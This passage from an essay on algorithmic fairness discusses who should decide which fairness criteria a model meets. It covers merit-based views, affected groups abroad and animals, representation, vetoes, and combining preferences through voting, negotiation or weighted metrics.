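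A power test has no pass mark, because every system gives some people more control than others. A company could also answer all four questions in reassuring prose, which would be another form of laundering. But some of the answers are easy to check. A contract shows whether a city has access to the vendor's test results, and an agency can count how many people appealed, how many won and how long they waited. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add the questions to existing procurement reviews and impact assessments. They point out that the EU AI Act only encourages organisations to involve affected groups "where appropriate".

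The proposal would give affected communities standing to influence a system's objectives before anyone deploys it, which is more than most people have now. Its weakest point is that these communities may still have no way to stop the project.

### Judging people on their merits

Other critics argue that group metrics already go too far, because they believe everyone deserves a decision based on their own ability or risk. If a court lowers its threshold for detaining members of one group to equalise error rates, it detains some people it would have released had they belonged to another group. This concern is part of Corbett-Davies and Goel's case for a single threshold, and US Justice Department lawyers raised a legal version of it against the 1978 hiring guidelines.

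Some lay people think a model should consider only whether applicants can repay, instead of comparing outcomes between groups. Luo and colleagues left four of their 30 participants out of the analysis because they held this view. One of the four thought that putting everyone through the same test was "fairer than fair".

In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested how common such views are. They gave 85 people 28 versions of a question about software that detects cancer. In one version, a model trained only on patients of race A was right 88% of the time, and one trained only on patients of race B was right 78%. Participants rated three combined models for fairness. The first was right 88% of the time for both races, the second 83% for both, and the third 88% for race A and 78% for race B.

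People preferred equal results when the separate models were equally accurate or when the question left out their accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, people tended to rate the model that kept that difference as fairer. Tong and colleagues conclude that people don't equate fairness with statistical equality.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it gives little support to the merit view. The first model is better than the third for race B and no worse for race A, so a hospital that could use either would have no reason to choose the third. Participants may have doubted that the first model was possible, or taken "fair" to mean faithful to the data. Patients also don't earn an accurate diagnosis by merit. The sample was unusually technical, because the researchers recruited through a computer science department, graduate dormitories and data-science groups on LinkedIn. The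 paper is also inconsistent about how a shortage of data affected the ratings, since its abstract links data imbalances to greater acceptance of the gap and its introduction links them to less acceptance.

A stronger argument for the merit view is that it can also expose discrimination. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) designed a merit-based metric after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported that his Apple Card credit limit was ten times his wife's, although their finances were similar. The metric matches each person with someone from another group who has similar qualifications and compares the model's predictions for the two.

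Its results depend on which qualifications count. Rahman and colleagues matched defendants by their number of earlier offences, which partly reflects where police patrol. The hospital model's costs had a similar flaw. Applying one threshold to such a score treats people equally only in a formal sense.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a way to tell which records deserve trust. It compares a camera system that detects crimes in progress with an algorithm that predicts crime from past patterns. Both can make more mistakes about minorities, and both operate in an unjust society. But camera footage of a robbery would be evidence of a robbery in any society. The paper argues that the historical data behind the predictions have value as evidence only in a society shaped by structural injustice. In lending, a borrower's missed payments would probably pass this test, and the default rate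 in her neighbourhood might fail it. Nobody can observe a just society to check, so applying the test still requires judgement.

Defenders of merit can answer that institutions should fix a flawed record rather than balance groups. The hospital case supports them on this point, because the better target needed no adjustment for race. But researchers noticed the flaw only because they compared Black and white patients with the same score. An institution that stops making such comparisons in the name of merit loses one of its best ways to check whether it is measuring merit.

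### People abroad, and animals

When a model built in California assesses a loan application from Nairobi, the borrower has no vote in California. If the people who bear a harm should decide whether it counts, that right should extend to people outside the country where the model's designers work.

Selbst and colleagues also give a practical reason, the *portability trap*, in which designers reuse a system in a setting it wasn't designed for. Their example is anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of electrical generators that French engineers developed for West Africa. The generators failed there partly because the engineers hadn't considered how villagers would share the power or pay for it. Fairness criteria can fail in the same way, as when a US audit counts Dalits and Brahmins together as Asian. Selbst and colleagues add that concerns about fairness may differ even between courts in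 one country.

A developer can't consult every country in which someone might use its model, and it may misunderstand local divisions. Local law can't always settle the matter, because some governments persecute the people who need protection. A workable compromise is to make the organisation that uses the model responsible. The bank in Nairobi would work with people there to choose which groups and harms to test for, and the developer would have to give it enough access to run the tests. Small lenders would need help to pay for this.

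Some researchers would also count harms to animals. In *Speciesist Bias in AI* (2022), Hagendorff, Bossert, Tse and Singer argued that fairness research ignores animals, although image datasets and language models reproduce attitudes that make harming farmed animals seem normal. Researchers later tested language models on SpeciesismBench (2025), a benchmark of about 1,000 items, and found that the models usually recognised speciesist statements but seldom condemned them. Counting harms to animals doesn't require measures of equality such as equal selection rates, which are meaningless for them. Researchers could instead test, for instance, whether a model's advice to farmers leads to worse conditions for their animals. The link between a model's words and an animal's suffering is still uncertain. Animals also can't describe what matters to them, so people would have to speak on their behalf.

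### Who speaks for a group?

Human groups need representatives too, and who represents them can determine the outcome. Selbst and colleagues warn that fairness researchers may become "accidental kingmakers". Groups that already know researchers or have a public voice get their concerns built into the technology, while other groups don't. Recruiting parents through the researchers' own social media is a small example of this.

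Advocacy organisations have experience and can keep up pressure for years, but their staff may see a system differently from the people they represent. Volunteers from among those people know the system first-hand, but a single parent with two jobs is unlikely to attend evening meetings. One remedy is to choose members of a council by lot from everyone the system has scored, and to pay them. This would still miss people who never applied, so the council would also need some members from organisations that work with them.

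Naudts (2024) builds on Young's model of inclusive democracy to propose institutions in which everyone can communicate their needs and experiences and have others recognise them. This requires more than including affected people on a panel. A disabled applicant may be on the panel and still have no influence if the discussion starts from a list of metrics that don't cover her problem.

Representatives also can't give a single view when their group doesn't share one. Cheng and colleagues' participants disagreed about whether the child-abuse tool should consider a family's race. One feared that this would allow systemic racism, while another wanted it so that the tool could counteract racial bias. Participants weren't unanimous on most of the pairs of cases they compared. The social workers and the parents gave similar patterns of answers, so the disagreement didn't come from their roles.

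Political disagreement is harder to resolve. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 people. Participants read about a hiring or bail algorithm that treated all groups equally, favoured historically marginalised groups, or favoured historically privileged ones. A control group read nothing about whom the algorithm favoured.

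People of all political views and backgrounds liked equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated favouring the marginalised as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as discrimination. In bail decisions, racial minorities disagreed with the dominant racial group about it.

Lima and colleagues attribute the split partly to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. The descriptions named no groups, so each participant could imagine different beneficiaries. Telling people that hiring or bail was systematically unjust didn't change their opinions of the algorithm, so more information alone may not produce agreement. The shared support for equal treatment is a useful starting point, but it doesn't settle which applicants are similar enough to deserve the same decision.

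### Consultation without a veto

An organisation can consult people carefully and then do what it had already planned. If those people can change the list of variables but not stop the project, the organisation will tend to respond to their objections to the project itself with small adjustments.

Giving every affected group a veto has drawbacks. A welfare model can harm the people it wrongly flags and help others by speeding up their applications, and either group could block a system that the other needs. A veto also protects existing practices, including decisions by biased caseworkers. One option between a veto and consultation is to pause a high-stakes public system if a representative council rejects it, until elected politicians vote on it in public and give their reasons. The politicians could overrule the council, but officials couldn't continue the project on their own.

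Private companies are harder to bind, since a job applicant can refuse a screening game only by giving up their chance at the job. A right to choose a human assessment would help, as long as employers don't treat applicants who use it as less motivated.

### Combining what people want

Once the right people are in the room, they still have to reach a decision, and voting on metrics may not produce one. Suppose three representatives rank the metrics they want to equalise:

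| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimant | False positive rate | Selection rate | False discovery rate |
| Group advocate | Selection rate | False discovery rate | False positive rate |
| Flagged claimant | False discovery rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |

The false positive rate beats the selection rate, the selection rate beats the false discovery rate, and the false discovery rate beats the false positive rate, each by two votes to one. No metric wins overall, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Voting also works badly for small minorities. A group that makes up 5% of claimants will lose whenever its interests conflict with everyone else's.

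Negotiation lets people explain why something matters to them. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without knowledge of AI learned about the metrics for a credit model, stated their own preferences, reviewed them together and negotiated a shared choice. Luo and colleagues say that negotiation is hard to run with large numbers of people, can end in deadlock, and doesn't remove biases that most participants share.

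Rahman and colleagues replace the single winner with adjustable weights. Their method trains a model to minimise

prediction error − λ × (*w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + … + *w*₈*R*₈)

Each *R* is one of eight fairness metrics, written as a ratio between groups, where 1 means equality. Each *w* is the weight people give that metric, and λ sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy.

In one case study, a model predicts which Americans will make ten or more medical visits in a year. The study assumes that health-care providers want similar predictions for white and non-white patients who are in similar health and will need frequent care, while public health officials want similar predictions for the two groups overall. Without a fairness term, the model predicts correctly about 86.6% of the time.

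| Weight on providers' metric | Weight on officials' metric | Providers' ratio | Officials' ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.4% |

Moving from the last row to the first raises the providers' ratio by 0.15 and lowers the officials' by only 0.03. Seeing these figures might help someone find a compromise that would be hard to reach by arguing about principles. The results for defendants are less useful because the inputs seem to have somehow revealed the outcome. The model predicts reoffending with about 96% accuracy, while COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on ProPublica's counts.

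No provider or official took part in the case study. Rahman and colleagues inferred each group's preferences from published literature. They call these preferences "hypothetical" and leave studies with real users to future work. The method therefore shows how to combine preferences once somebody has collected them. Guessed preferences could be worse than none, because a hospital could present its own assumptions as a compromise between groups it never consulted.

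A weighted sum can also hide a bad result. With equal weights, ratios of 1.0 and 0.6 give the same total as two ratios of 0.8, although the first pair leaves one side with nearly all of the unfairness. Requiring each metric to meet a minimum before adding them up would prevent this.

Changing the weights can't fix a flawed prediction target. Counting medical visits has the same fault as predicting cost, because it treats a patient who is ill but can't get an appointment as having low needs. A patients' representative who could adjust all eight weights would still have no way to object to that.
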